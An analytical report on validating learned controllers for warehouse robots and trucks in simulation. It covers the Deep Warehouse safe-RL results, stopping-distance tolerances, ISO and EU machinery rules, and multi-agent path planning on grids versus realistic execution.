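| Least cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They plot the failure rates as curves and report that failures fell consistently as the settings became more cautious. They also report that DVAE was significantly safer in most environments. With 100 trials each, these results are unlikely to be due to luck. But $w$ equals $1 - \alpha$ in all three settings, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of caution from the effect of ignoring entropy.

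DVAE also had a head start in the comparison, because it had already practised in a model built from an expert system's records. The paper describes no such preparation for DQN and PPO. A learner with thousands of examples of competent driving should crash less than one that starts from nothing. Testing whether the risk formula itself helps would require giving DQN the same practice without the formula. A site owner would also want the expert system's own failure rate as a baseline.

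A low failure count per episode can be misleading, since a taxi that never moves may never fail. The 2020 paper also reports reward as a separate measure in five environments, including a 41 × 41 version of ASRS-Lab, and finds DVAE comparable to DQN and PPO. However, DVAE was less stable. In Deep Line Wars, training diverged at the middle and least cautious settings, and the researchers stopped it early. They call this sensitivity to settings a significant issue. Tuning the settings on a working site would require repeated trials, each carrying some risk.

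Before the reward test, DVAE trained for 2 million steps inside the predictive model with a horizon of 40. Andersen and colleagues equate this to 50,000 steps in the real environment (2 million divided by 40), since each run of 40 predicted steps needs one real state to start from. At one step per second, that is 14 hours of operation instead of 23 days.

The saving is real but smaller than it sounds, because the calculation leaves out the records used to train the predictive model. The danger of the 50,000 steps also depends on which controller takes them, and for a safety claim this matters more than the number of steps. The paper describes it in two ways. In the printed algorithm, each practice run starts from a recorded state, so the expert system took the steps. In the description of the data flow, the learner sends its first action to the environment, so a controller still in training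 took them.

### How quickly the predictions go wrong

A predictive model that takes its own output as input drifts away from the system it imitates. Andersen and colleagues measured this drift for 14 environments. They express the error as the side length of a square of wrong pixels, so an error of 32 means 32 × 32 pixels are wrong. For the 41 × 41 grid, the error was 0.43 after 10 steps and 43.02 after 100.

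The growth they describe as exponential is closer to quadratic. Exponential growth would multiply the error by the same factor every 25 steps. Instead, the factor falls from 3.5 between 25 and 50 steps, where the error rises from 2.98 to 10.50, to 2.4 between 50 and 75 steps and 1.7 between 75 and 100. Quadratic growth would multiply the error by four each time the horizon doubles, and the error grows 3.5 times from 25 to 50 steps and 4.1 times from 50 to 100.

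| Steps ahead | Measured error, 41 × 41 grid | Quadratic curve through the value at 50 | Exponential curve through the values at 25 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 1.40 |
| 25 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 2.98 |
| 50 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 10.50 |
| 75 | 25.06 | 23.63 | 37.00 |
| 100 | 43.02 | 42.00 | 130.36 |

An exponential curve through the first and last measurements fits no better, since it gives 3.3 at 50 steps. On the smaller grids, the error grows by a factor of 3.4 to 3.9 each time the number of steps doubles, much as it does on the large grid and in the Atari game Breakout. This may be because the measure is cumulative. If the error of each prediction grows in proportion to the number of steps, the sum of these errors grows with the square of that number. Five measurements per environment can't prove a law, and the pattern may not hold beyond 100 steps, but it is wrong to call the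 growth within this range exponential.

The horizon sets a trade-off between accuracy and real data. For 2 million practice steps, a horizon of 100 needs 20,000 real starting states but the error reaches 43, while a horizon of 10 needs 200,000 and keeps the error at 0.43. At the chosen horizon of 40, the quadratic curve gives an error of about 6.7, or about 45 wrong pixels. Andersen and colleagues conclude that predictions of up to 100 steps are accurate enough for practice, but they report practice only up to 40 steps.

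Whether 45 wrong pixels are acceptable depends on the claim. For an estimate of delivery times, a taxi drawn slightly out of place in a far corner hardly matters. For a claim about collisions, the same error may move or erase the taxi directly ahead. A pixel count treats the two alike. A tester concerned with collisions would do better to measure the error in the positions of nearby taxis, over the few steps that a taxi needs to stop. (How errors of this kind add up to a bound on the controller's performance belongs with the calculation of real failure rates, later on.)

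### The simulator as the "real environment"

In the 2020 paper's experiments, "real environment" means ASRS-Lab or a game. The researchers wrote expert systems for these programs, recorded those systems running, and trained the predictive model on the recordings. The error of 43.02 is therefore the difference between two programs. The experiments do not measure how much ASRS-Lab differs from a real warehouse.

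Andersen and colleagues state that ASRS-Lab "can accurately model real-world warehouse environments at high speed", but the evidence that follows concerns only speed. They compared how many actions a taxi performs in the real system and in the simulator, which shows how much faster the simulator runs. A simulator that did not model braking at all could pass this test. To show accuracy, they would have to compare something like simulated travel times, queues or stopping distances with measurements from a real warehouse.

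The wording in 2019 was more careful. Andersen and colleagues concede that Deep Warehouse "does not behave identical to a real-world system", but consider it adequate for determining training time and performance. That is plausible for ranking learning methods but doubtful for absolute training times, because noise, faults and missing sensor data could all slow learning on a real grid.

On a real site, the predictive model would learn from the site's own records, so errors in ASRS-Lab would not pass into the controller. They affect only the evidence that the method works. But the records would cover only the old controller's driving. Once the new controller drives all 20 taxis, each taxi would meet neighbours that behave differently from those in the records, so the predictive model would be out of date from the first day. In 2019, Andersen and colleagues listed as open the related question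 of whether robots whose controllers keep changing can work well together. They also asked how to keep a robot within defined safety limits, and what it would do after a fire or a collision of a kind it had never encountered.

The results therefore support the claim that, in these simulated environments, practice in a model trained on an expert's records, combined with cautious settings, reduces failures during later training compared with DQN and PPO starting from scratch. This is useful for choosing a learning method, but it doesn't give a site owner a collision rate for training or operation, or grounds for removing the protective layer.

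### Later work and real storage systems

In a follow-up the same year, *Safer Reinforcement Learning for Agents in Industrial Grid-Warehousing*, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2020) add external knowledge to the constraint and the risk-directed exploration. They again report performance comparable to ordinary algorithms with a substantially lower risk of catastrophic states. The paper links to the same Deep Warehouse code, so it extends the method but still leaves a gap between the simulator and a physical warehouse. cair last updated that code in February 2022, and by March 2025 the repository had no forks, which are copies other developers make to build on a program.

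*Reinforcement Learning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Pathfinding in AutoStore system* (2023), a University of Bergen master's thesis, comes closer to real storage systems by using historical operations from several AutoStore customers. It adapts PRIMAL2, a method in which each robot plans its own path from a limited view, and converts the continuous records into discrete steps for training. The trained controller coped well with different layouts and numbers of robots, but only in simulation. Speed changes and turns take time on the real grid, and coarse steps could hide them, so the conversion needs checking before anyone uses the results to support a claim about collisions.

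Mitterer and colleagues' learned controller decides where to put the bins that block access to a wanted one. It shortened the cycle time by up to 36.98% compared with existing rules. They had no real data, so they checked the simulator by watching animations and trying fixed and extreme values. As expected, the average cycle time rose from 10.91 seconds in a nearly empty store to 19.64 seconds in a full one. Such checks can reveal programming errors, but a simulator can pass them all and still give the wrong cycle time. This simulator also has only one robot on the grid, so it cannot show collisions between robots. Mitterer and colleagues found no evidence of reinforcement learning in AutoStore's core system, though they note that most of its decision rules are proprietary.

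None of these later projects ran a learned controller on a physical storage grid. Before trying that, researchers could use records like those in the Bergen thesis to train the predictive model on part of a site's history and measure its errors on the rest.

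## From a safety claim to a list of what the simulator must get right

The Deep Warehouse experiments support a claim about which learning method fails less often. A site owner usually needs a different claim, such as that trucks will not collide. A tester can work backwards from that claim to find which parts of reality the simulator has to match and how closely.

### Five steps from claim to tolerance

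Suppose driverless trucks follow one another down long aisles, and the owner wants to replace their hand-written controller with a learned one. The tester can proceed in five steps.

1. Write down the claim with its operating conditions. Nobody can test "the trucks are safe". A testable version is that on a dry, level floor, at up to 3 metres per second and with loads of up to 500 kg, a truck under the learned controller stops before it reaches a stationary truck ahead.
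2. List the hazards. This claim covers one, a truck running into the truck ahead. A load that slides off during hard braking is a separate hazard and needs its own claim.
3. Trace each hazard to the physical or human process that causes it. A truck hits the one ahead because it brakes too late or too weakly. Slow sensors, lost radio messages and long computations make it brake late, while dust, heavy loads and worn brakes make it brake weakly. People start some of these chains, for instance by leaving a pallet just around a corner.
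4. Name the variables involved. Here they are the truck's speed, the delay before its brakes act, its deceleration and the gap to the truck ahead.
5. Set the error that each variable can tolerate before the verdict changes.

Without the fifth step the list has no natural end, because almost everything in a warehouse has some small effect on traffic.

Manufacturers selling in Europe already have to do part of this work. Annex III of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's new machinery law, requires them to determine the limits of a machine's use (including foreseeable misuse), identify its hazards, and estimate each risk from the severity and probability of injury. To identify hazards, a tester can also start from an existing list. The International Organization for Standardization's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of its standard for driverless trucks (ISO 3691-4),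 has an annex of significant hazards.

### A worked example: stopping distance

A robot travelling at speed $v$ covers a distance $vt$ during the delay $t$ before its brakes act, and then $v^2/(2a)$ while it slows down at a constant deceleration $a$:

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 3 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², it needs 0.6 + 2.25 = 2.85 metres to stop. If a dusty floor or a heavy load reduces the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², it needs 3.6 metres. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.)

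In a grid simulator where robots stop instantly, it looks safe for one robot to follow another with a gap of one 1-metre cell. On a real floor, if the robot ahead jams and stops dead, the follower travels 0.6 metres before its brakes act and has only 0.4 metres left to slow down. It hits the other robot at 2.7 m/s, almost its full speed.

The result is different if the robot ahead brakes normally. When both robots decelerate at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks only by the 0.6 metres the follower covers during the delay, so 1 metre is enough. But if the follower carries a heavy load and decelerates at only 1.5 m/s², it needs a gap of 1.35 metres, and with 1 metre it hits the robot ahead at about 1 m/s. When one robot brakes after another, the difference between their decelerations can matter more than the average. A simulator that gives every robot the same average deceleration would miss this collision.

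The formula also gives the tolerances for the original claim, in which the obstacle is stationary. The table shows how much each variable can change, with the others held fixed, before the robot fails to stop in time.

| Variable | Value in the simulator | Verdict changes at, with a 3 m gap | Verdict changes at, with a 4 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 m/s | 3.09 m/s | 3.62 m/s |
| Delay | 0.2 s | 0.25 s | 0.58 s |
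| Deceleration | 2 m/s² | 1.88 m/s² | 1.32 m/s² |
| Gap | 3 m or 4 m | 0.15 m shorter | 1.15 m shorter |

With a 3-metre gap, the safety claim holds only if the simulated deceleration is at most 6% too high, but with a 4-metre gap it holds even if the real deceleration is a third lower than the simulated one. A site can therefore make up for a poor simulator by requiring a larger gap, although fewer trucks will then fit in each aisle.

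Each tolerance holds only if the other variables are exactly right. With a 3-metre gap, suppose the real robot drives at 3.05 m/s, has a delay of 0.22 seconds and decelerates at 1.95 m/s². Each of these errors is within its own tolerance, but the robot needs 3.06 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. Testing the worst plausible combination is therefore safer than changing one variable at a time. Where no formula exists, a tester can find the tolerances by changing the variables in the simulator and rerunning the test until the verdict changes.

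The same procedure shows what the tester can leave out. Shelf colour does not appear in the formula or affect anything in it, so the simulated shelves can all be grey unless cameras steer the robot. If the camera software takes 0.3 seconds longer to recognise a dark shelf in dim light, the robot travels another 0.9 metres and needs 3.75 metres to stop, which breaks the claim for a 3-metre gap. Very dark surfaces also reflect less laser light, so colour is worth a quick check on robots with laser sensors. The mix of orders does not affect the stopping distance, but it determines how often trucks meet, which matters for other kinds of claim.

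### Five kinds of claim

**One method is safer than another.** A warehouse might want to know whether controller A causes fewer collisions than controller B when both process the same orders. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be their real violation rates, with $r_A < r_B$, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the simulator's errors about them. The simulated difference is

$$(r_B + e_B) - (r_A + e_A) = (r_B - r_A) + (e_B - e_A)$$

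The simulator ranks the two controllers correctly as long as its errors for them differ by less than their real collision rates do, even if both errors are large. In the first section's example of unrealistically good brakes, the errors were −1 and −2 collisions per thousand hours. They differed by 1 while the real rates differed by 2, so the ranking was still correct. The ranking can be wrong when the two controllers collide for different reasons, so the tester has to know what causes each one's collisions, which a collision count alone does not show.

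**A given failure can happen.** An engineer may suspect that two trucks can permanently block each other in a narrow aisle. One simulated run that ends this way supports the suspicion if real trucks could carry out every step leading up to it. The simulator must include whatever causes the blockage, but it can be badly wrong about how often the blockage occurs. The main danger is that the blockage occurs only in the simulator, so the engineer should try to reproduce it with real trucks at walking pace. The engineer can conclude much less from a search that finds no blockage, since the simulator may lack the cause or the search may have missed it.

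**A planning rule is never broken.** For example, the planner never reserves the same cell for two robots at once. This claim concerns the planner's logic, so brakes and friction don't matter, and a plain grid simulator may be enough. The simulator must still reproduce the exact rule and the order in which messages arrive, because requests that cross on the network are a common cause of failure in reservation systems. Simulated runs can disprove the claim, but they can prove it only if they cover every case, and a crowded grid has far too many states for that. If the planner is a neural network, the usual solution is to pass its output through a short hand-written check that rejects forbidden reservations, and then prove that the check works.

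Even a perfect proof covers only reservations. A robot that brakes late can slide into a cell reserved for another, so claiming that two robots never physically occupy the same cell still requires the simulator to get the stopping distance right.

**Violations stay below a rate.** Here the owner might claim fewer than one collision per 10,000 operating hours. If $f_i$ is the number of times per hour that dangerous situation $i$ arises and $p_i$ is the probability that it ends in a collision, the rate is

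$$r = \sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

The simulator has to get both factors right for every situation that contributes much to the sum, which makes a rate the most demanding of the five claims. Suppose simulated trucks meet at a blind corner 20 times an hour, and one meeting in 500,000 ends in a collision. This gives 0.4 collisions per 10,000 hours, well below the limit. If real trucks meet there twice as often, and each meeting is twice as likely to end in a collision, the rate is 1.6 and the claim is false. Braking tests can help estimate $p_i$, but $f_i$ depends on orders, breakdowns and the habits of the people on site. The simulated sum also omits collisions from any situation that nobody thought to simulate.

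**Harm in a contact stays below a limit.** A robot arm at a picking station may be allowed to touch a person as long as it does not push too hard. A simple model treats the arm and the person as two masses with a spring between them. If they meet at speed $v$, their combined effective mass is $m$ and the stiffness of the contact is $k$, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{m\,k}$$

With $v$ = 0.5 m/s, $m$ = 2 kg and $k$ = 20,000 N/m, the force is 100 newtons. If the limit were 120 newtons, either the real speed could be 20% higher than the simulated one or the real stiffness 44% higher before the force reached the limit. These values are again invented. The formula covers a forearm that the robot pushes aside. A hand clamped against a shelf cannot move away, so the force also depends on how hard the motors keep pushing. For this kind of claim, the warehouse layout and the number of orders are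 irrelevant, and a grid simulator is useless.

| Claim | Warehouse example | What the simulator must get right | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method is safer than another | Controller A collides less often than B | The causes of both controllers' collisions, with similar errors for both | The absolute rates |
| A given failure can happen | Two trucks block each other for good | The mechanism, and whether each step is physically possible | How often it happens |
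| A planning rule is never broken | No cell has two reservations at once | The rule's logic, and the order and delay of messages | Brakes, friction, appearance |
| Violations stay below a rate | Fewer than one collision per 10,000 hours | How often dangerous situations arise and how often they end badly | Only details that affect neither |
| Harm in a contact stays below a limit | An arm pushes a picker with less than 120 N | Speed, mass, stiffness and shape at the point of contact | Layout, orders, how often contact occurs |

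### How a protective layer changes the question

So far, only the learned controller has been responsible for stopping the truck. Trucks that share aisles with people normally also have a protective layer, a separate safety function that acts regardless of the controller's output. Typically, a certified laser scanner monitors a zone in front of the truck and cuts the drive power when something enters it.

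The claim that the truck does not hit a person then depends mainly on the scanner, the brakes and the speed limit. The stopping-distance formula still applies, with the length of the scanner's zone in place of the gap, but engineers can measure all its inputs on a real truck. Within the speed limit, a bad learned controller is generally still safe, but it can, for example, swing the rear of the truck into someone the scanner doesn't cover or turn so sharply that the load falls off.

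The simulator must instead estimate how often the learned controller triggers the scanner and whether blockages follow. Suppose each of 50 trucks triggers its scanner once every four hours and loses 20 seconds each time. In four hours, the fleet loses about 17 truck-minutes, a negligible 0.14% of its capacity. But suppose also that one stop in 50, or one every four hours, leaves two trucks facing each other, each inside the other's zone, so that neither can move. If eight trucks wait 15 minutes for a technician, the fleet loses another 120 truck-minutes, about seven times the loss from all the ordinary stops.

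Blockages are also a safety problem because each one brings a technician onto the floor among the trucks. At this site, which runs around the clock, that happens six times a day. Frequent false stops also tempt staff to switch the scanner off. The European regulation requires that protective devices not be easy to bypass, which suggests its drafters expected some staff to try to disable them.

To estimate blockages, the simulator needs the shape and length of the scanner's zone, the rule for restarting after a stop, and how trucks queue. It doesn't need contact forces. A simulator that leaves out the scanner will let two trucks pass 30 cm apart and never show a blockage. The restart rule can differ from site to site, since the regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human help only if this creates no hazard.

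The tester should log every scanner stop as a separate event. If the simulator reports only collisions, a controller that relies on the scanner for routine braking will look as good as one that drives carefully.

In cube storage, the protective layer is often a barrier that keeps people off the grid, away from the robots. It does not stop the robots from colliding with each other, so a claim about damage to robots still depends entirely on the controller.

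### What the safety standards require

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including those that suppliers call automated guided vehicles or autonomous mobile robots. According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, the brakes must be able to stop the truck within the range of its person detection, given the speed, friction, floor, gradient and load. This is the stopping-distance condition from the worked example, with the variables that determine it. The brakes must also engage when the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering, and the truck must begin to stop if it exceeds its rated speed. The load must stay in place even during an emergency stop.

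The final draft adds that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safety, and it sets requirements for preparing that zone. A certificate for the truck alone therefore doesn't show whether a particular warehouse is safe. The draft does not apply to trucks steered only by rails or other mechanical guides, which probably excludes many cube-storage robots. It also does not cover the additional hazards of extreme conditions such as those in freezers.

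ISO 10218 applies to industrial robot arms, such as those at picking stations. The 2011 edition required the same reliability for almost every safety function. In the 2025 edition, the required reliability depends on the function, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. Reliability is expressed as a performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest).

| Safety function of a robot arm | Default performance level |
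|---|---|
| Emergency stop, which ends all hazardous functions | c |
| Protective stop, which a protective device triggers | d |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm per second | d |

Level d means a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A designer may choose a different level after a more extensive risk assessment. For arms that may touch people, the standard limits pressure and force, and distinguishes between body parts that the robot clamps and those it only pushes. It also creates a class with lower requirements for very weak robots, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new method for measuring the maximum force of such a robot. When a real arm is available, measuring its force gives better evidence for a contact claim than any simulation.

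On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed the new ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. But the listing is under the old Machinery Directive, which the new regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers should check whether the Commission has also listed the standard under the regulation.

### What European law requires

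The Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, sets out two ways for autonomous mobile machines to protect people. A machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The risk assessment determines whether it needs one or both. Cube storage systems usually work in enclosed zones, while trucks in shared aisles usually carry detection devices. The risk assessment must also cover interactions between machines that work together as a single system, so testing one truck on its own is not enough for a coordinated fleet.

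Several requirements concern learning directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Even while learning, the machine may not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. This would stop a controller from shortening its scanner's zone to save time. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and movement space. In the terms used above, this last requirement is a planning rule that the machine may never break, and a hand-written check on the controller's commands is probably the easiest way to show compliance.

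The strictest rules apply when machine learning performs the safety function itself. The regulation includes such components in a short list of high-risk products, alongside vehicle lifts, and the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* states that every product on the list needs an independent third-party assessment. A category can join the list only if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk.

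It is unclear what counts as "self-evolving". The phrase suggests software that keeps changing after installation, which would exclude a neural network that stopped learning at the factory. Intertek (2025) reads it more broadly, arguing that unpredictability comes from the training process, whether or not learning continues afterwards. By that reading, most safety components based on machine learning need the stricter treatment. Intertek is a testing company and would gain business from the broader reading, but its argument has some merit, since a frozen network can still respond badly to situations missing from its training data. In September 2025, industry groups warned in a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) that companies and authorities might interpret some of the new requirements differently.

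The European Union did not postpone them when it amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026, but it did change how the regulation fits together with the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Before the change, a learned safety component in a machine would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems. Now only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to machinery directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. They cover the AI Act's technical requirements, along with quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new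 Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes.

Manufacturers should in practice need one assessment instead of two, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. *AI Omnibus deal*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, objects that the harms of AI don't fit neatly into product safety law. Machinery law seems a natural place for rules about trucks hitting pickers. The objection is more convincing for a camera system that also records how fast each picker works.

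Most learned controllers in warehouses only choose routes or assign orders. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* reports that, under the revised rules, AI used solely to optimise performance does not automatically count as a safety component. An owner relying on this exemption needs a protective layer that keeps people safe without the controller's help. The exemption does not remove the Machinery Regulation's general requirement that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

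### Should learned components perform safety functions?

Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive, but he opposes making it responsible for safety in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026). There are good engineering reasons for his position. Engineers can list most of the ways a laser scanner fails and design it so that a fault stops the truck. When a neural network overlooks a person, there is no fault to detect because the software has run normally. Retraining produces a different network, so much of the earlier test evidence no longer applies. If the controller and the safety function use the same camera, one dirty lens can disable both.

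One argument for learned safety functions is that conventional ones miss some hazards. A typical safety scanner sweeps a single horizontal plane close to the floor, so it can miss a load that sticks out at chest height. Like ordinary navigation software, it also treats a person and a pallet alike. A learned detector could recognise the person earlier and slow the truck before the scanner has to intervene. If the detector would prevent injuries that the scanner cannot, refusing to use it means those injuries still happen. The Machinery Regulation permits such components, subject to outside assessment.

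Much of the disagreement disappears if the learned detector can only make the truck more cautious. It may reduce the speed or widen the scanner's zone, but it may not cancel a stop. If the detector misses someone, the truck is then about as safe as it would be without the detector, as long as nobody has raised the speed limit or removed some scanners because they expected the detector to work. The simulator then has to show that the extra slowing does not cause too many blockages, which a good traffic simulator can do.

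Replacing the scanner is much harder to justify. The detector would have to miss people about as rarely as the scanner fails. For a function at performance level d, that means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. To support such a claim, the simulator would have to accurately reproduce how people look, how they move and when they are hidden by shelves, including in situations that almost never occur.

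## Choosing the level of detail: grid, vehicle motion or full physics

Warehouse simulators fall roughly into four levels of detail: a plain grid with equal time steps, a grid with rules for turning and acceleration, continuous vehicle motion with delays, and full physics with simulated sensors. A plain grid is enough to test whether a route planner ever reserves one cell for two robots. Testing whether a camera detects a person half hidden by a shelf requires realistic images. A more detailed simulator can support more kinds of claim, but each simulated hour takes longer to compute, so the tester can run fewer of them.

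### Planning routes on a plain grid

Most research on the plain grid concerns multi-agent path finding (MAPF), which means planning collision-free routes for many robots. The planner receives a map divided into cells, with a start and a goal for each robot. Time advances in equal steps, and in each step every robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots collide if they occupy the same cell at the same step or swap cells. The usual objective is to minimise the sum of costs, which is the number of steps each robot needs to reach its goal, added up over all robots. In the lifelong version, a robot that reaches its goal immediately gets another, and the score is throughput, the number of goals reached per unit of time.

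Most of these planners are hand-written, and they are the baselines that a learned controller for warehouse traffic has to beat. Many learned controllers also train on the same kind of grid and share its assumptions that robots start, stop and change direction instantly, that every move takes the same time, that commands arrive without delay, and that each robot follows the plan exactly.

The standard version also ignores the size of the robots. Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026), in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding*, work out when this matters. Suppose one round robot drives east into a cell while another leaves the same cell northwards. Halfway through the step, their centres are $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$ cells apart, so on a grid of 1-metre cells the plan is safe only for robots up to about 71 cm wide. Two 80 cm robots would collide, although they never share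 a cell at the end of a step and never swap cells.

Turning causes a more common problem. Suppose robot A has to make 20 one-metre moves at 1 m/s. On the grid, this takes 20 seconds. If the route includes six turns of 2 seconds each, the trip takes 32 seconds. Speeding up and braking at 1 m/s² adds another second on each straight stretch. Six turns divide the route into seven stretches, so the trip takes 39 seconds, almost twice as long as planned.

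Now suppose robot A reaches a crossing after 12 moves and four turns, while robot B reaches it after 20 moves in a straight line. The grid planner calculates arrival times of 12 seconds for A and 20 for B, a gap of 8 seconds. But the four turns delay A by 8 seconds, so both robots arrive at 20 seconds if acceleration is ignored.

### What each level can show

| Level | What it represents | What it leaves out | Computing cost | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
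|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | Cells, routes, orders, reservations | Turning time, acceleration, robot size, delays | Lowest; planners handle thousands of robots | A planning rule is never broken; a rough comparison of routing methods | Collision rates, stopping distances, exact delivery times |
| Grid with motion rules | Also heading, turning time and a few fixed speeds | Intermediate speeds, late messages, wheel slip | Low; planners handle hundreds of robots | Vehicles that cannot turn or stop at once can follow a plan | Collision rates, effects of delays |
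| Continuous motion | Exact positions and shapes, acceleration, robots that run late | Usually sensors, and often people | Moderate; up to about 2,000 robots | Throughput, blockages and traffic conflicts, if speeds and delays match the site | What a robot detects, how hard it hits |
| Full physics with sensors | Also forces, grip, camera and laser data | Anything nobody modelled, such as a dirty lens | High; often only tens of robots | Detection and contact, if the sensor and contact models match measurements | Rates of very rare events, because few simulated hours are affordable |

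In *GRACE*, Zang, Mannucci and colleagues (2026) measured part of this trade-off with a simulator that runs the same task on a grid, on a roadmap (a network of points and lines drawn through the free space) and in continuous space. They tested up to eight robots on a 5 × 5 metre floor. The grid routes were about 23% longer in total than the continuous ones, and planning them took about 2.4% as long. The roadmap routes were 8–18% longer than the continuous ones, and planning them took between 0.16% and 1.6% as long. By these averages, the roadmap gave shorter routes and faster planning than the grid, although the paper describes grids as faster than roadmaps.

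In the same test, the last robot in the simplified models arrived in 52–61% of the time it took in the continuous model. Robots in the simplified models reach full speed at once, so the shorter times don't reflect an advantage of simple planning, and Zang and colleagues warn that the times are not directly comparable. A tester who took them at face value would underestimate how long the fleet needs to finish.

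On a laptop, their simulator ran about 10.6 times faster than real time with 550 robots and 1.8 times faster with 2,500. At the higher speed, simulating 10,000 operating hours would take 39 days. A grid simulator that ran a thousand times faster than real time, as Deep Warehouse does, would need 10 hours, and a full-physics simulator that only kept up with real time would need almost 14 months. Using more computers would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computing cost. To test a claim about a rare collision, the tester may therefore have to choose between simulating a few hours accurately and simulating many hours inaccurately.

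### Keeping a plan collision-free when robots run late

One way to prevent A and B from meeting at the crossing is to make all robots wait at the end of each step until the slowest has finished. This is safe but slow. If six in every 20 moves include a turn, and ten robots turn independently, at least one of them is turning in 97% of steps. Nearly every step then lasts 3 seconds instead of 1, and a 20-move trip takes about 59 seconds, compared with 32 without the waiting.

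A better method fixes the order in which robots pass through each shared cell and ignores the planned times. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) use a version called the action dependency graph in *Advancing MAPF Toward the Real World*. The program lists each robot's moves and turns in sequence. Wherever two robots use the same cell, it adds a rule that the second may enter only after the first has reported leaving. In the example, A goes first because the grid plan put it first. If A is late, B waits in front of the crossing, whether the delay is 8 seconds or 8 minutes.

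Delays then can't cause a collision, so a simulator used to test this scheme can be quite wrong about travel times. But it must accurately simulate whether each robot stays on its route, stops before the first cell it may not yet enter, and sends correct reports. Stopping in time again depends on stopping distance. If A's load still hangs over the crossing when A reports that it has left, the program lets B drive into the load.

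Making robots pass in a fixed order reduces throughput, because one robot's delay spreads to others. While robot B waits for robot A, a third robot may be waiting for B, and if A breaks down, every robot scheduled to pass after A will eventually stop. Some grid plans leave a ring of robots waiting for each other forever. Yan and colleagues prevent this deadlock by adding stopping points between cells, which works only if a robot's diameter is at most half the width of a cell.

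The scheme also makes robots brake unnecessarily. A robot approaching a shared cell has to slow down until the robot in front reports leaving, even if that robot will be gone in time. *WinkTPG* (Yan, Smith and Li, 2025) removes much of this waiting by planning the speeds of all robots together. The paper reports solutions up to 51.7% better than the action dependency graph's, measured by the total time robots need to reach their goals, and the method can plan the speeds of 1,000 robots within a second.

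However, the safety argument now depends on timing. With the action dependency graph, a robot can be late by any amount without causing a collision. WinkTPG guarantees the order in which robots pass only if timing errors stay within an assumed limit, or with a certain probability if the errors follow an assumed random pattern. A site that switches to this faster method therefore has to measure how late its robots run. Its simulator also has to model those delays accurately, which was not necessary for safety with the action dependency graph.

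Learned controllers often choose only the next move, so a scheme that fixes the order in which robots pass can plan only one step at a time. Robots may then have to stop and start at every cell. A controller that plans several moves ahead would probably suit such a scheme better.

### Whether the best grid plans stay the best

Jingtian Yan of Carnegie Mellon University is the first author of both papers and of three more on the gap between grid plans and real driving. Much of this work uses SMART (Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed), a simulator that accepts a plan from any grid planner, converts it into moves and turns, and enforces the order in which simulated robots pass as they carry it out. Each robot has its own motor controller and can run late.

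SMART works with two physics simulators, ARGoS3 for fleets of up to 2,000 robots and Isaac Sim for more accurate physics. Earlier tools built on the robotics simulator Gazebo handled fewer than 50 robots, partly because Gazebo computes many details that don't affect traffic. SMART takes each robot's position directly from the simulator, so even on Isaac Sim it tests motion and coordination but not whether a robot can work out its position from its sensors. The team also ran SMART with real mobile robots.

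SMART can show whether a plan that scores well on the grid also does well when robots have to turn and accelerate. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution*. They used six maps, one of them a warehouse, with three fleet sizes and five sets of starts and goals for each map. They gave a planner that keeps improving its solution up to 60 seconds on each problem. They then ran every plan it produced along the way in SMART and measured how long the robots took on average.

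Plans with a lower sum of costs generally also ran faster, so the grid got the broad ranking right. But plans with the same sum of costs could take noticeably different times. To find out why, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the average execution time from features of the plan:

| Features used for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Number of robots | 43.2% |
| Number of turns | 17.9% |
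| Sum of costs | 17.8% |
| Sum of costs and number of turns | 7.0% |
| All the features they extracted | 3.4% |

The number of turns, which the standard planner does not account for, predicted driving time just as well as the score the planner optimizes. Someone with only a grid simulator can therefore improve a comparison with little effort by counting each robot's turns and adding the time they take to its travel time.

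A second experiment compared planners that ignore turning, planners that include it, and planners that also include speed and acceleration limits. Including turns cut the average driving time by 27–33%, and including speed and acceleration limits cut it by a further 17–20%. The grid ranking did not hold in this experiment. Even a grid planner that had found the best possible plan by its own measure did worse than quicker, less thorough planners with a better model of the robot.

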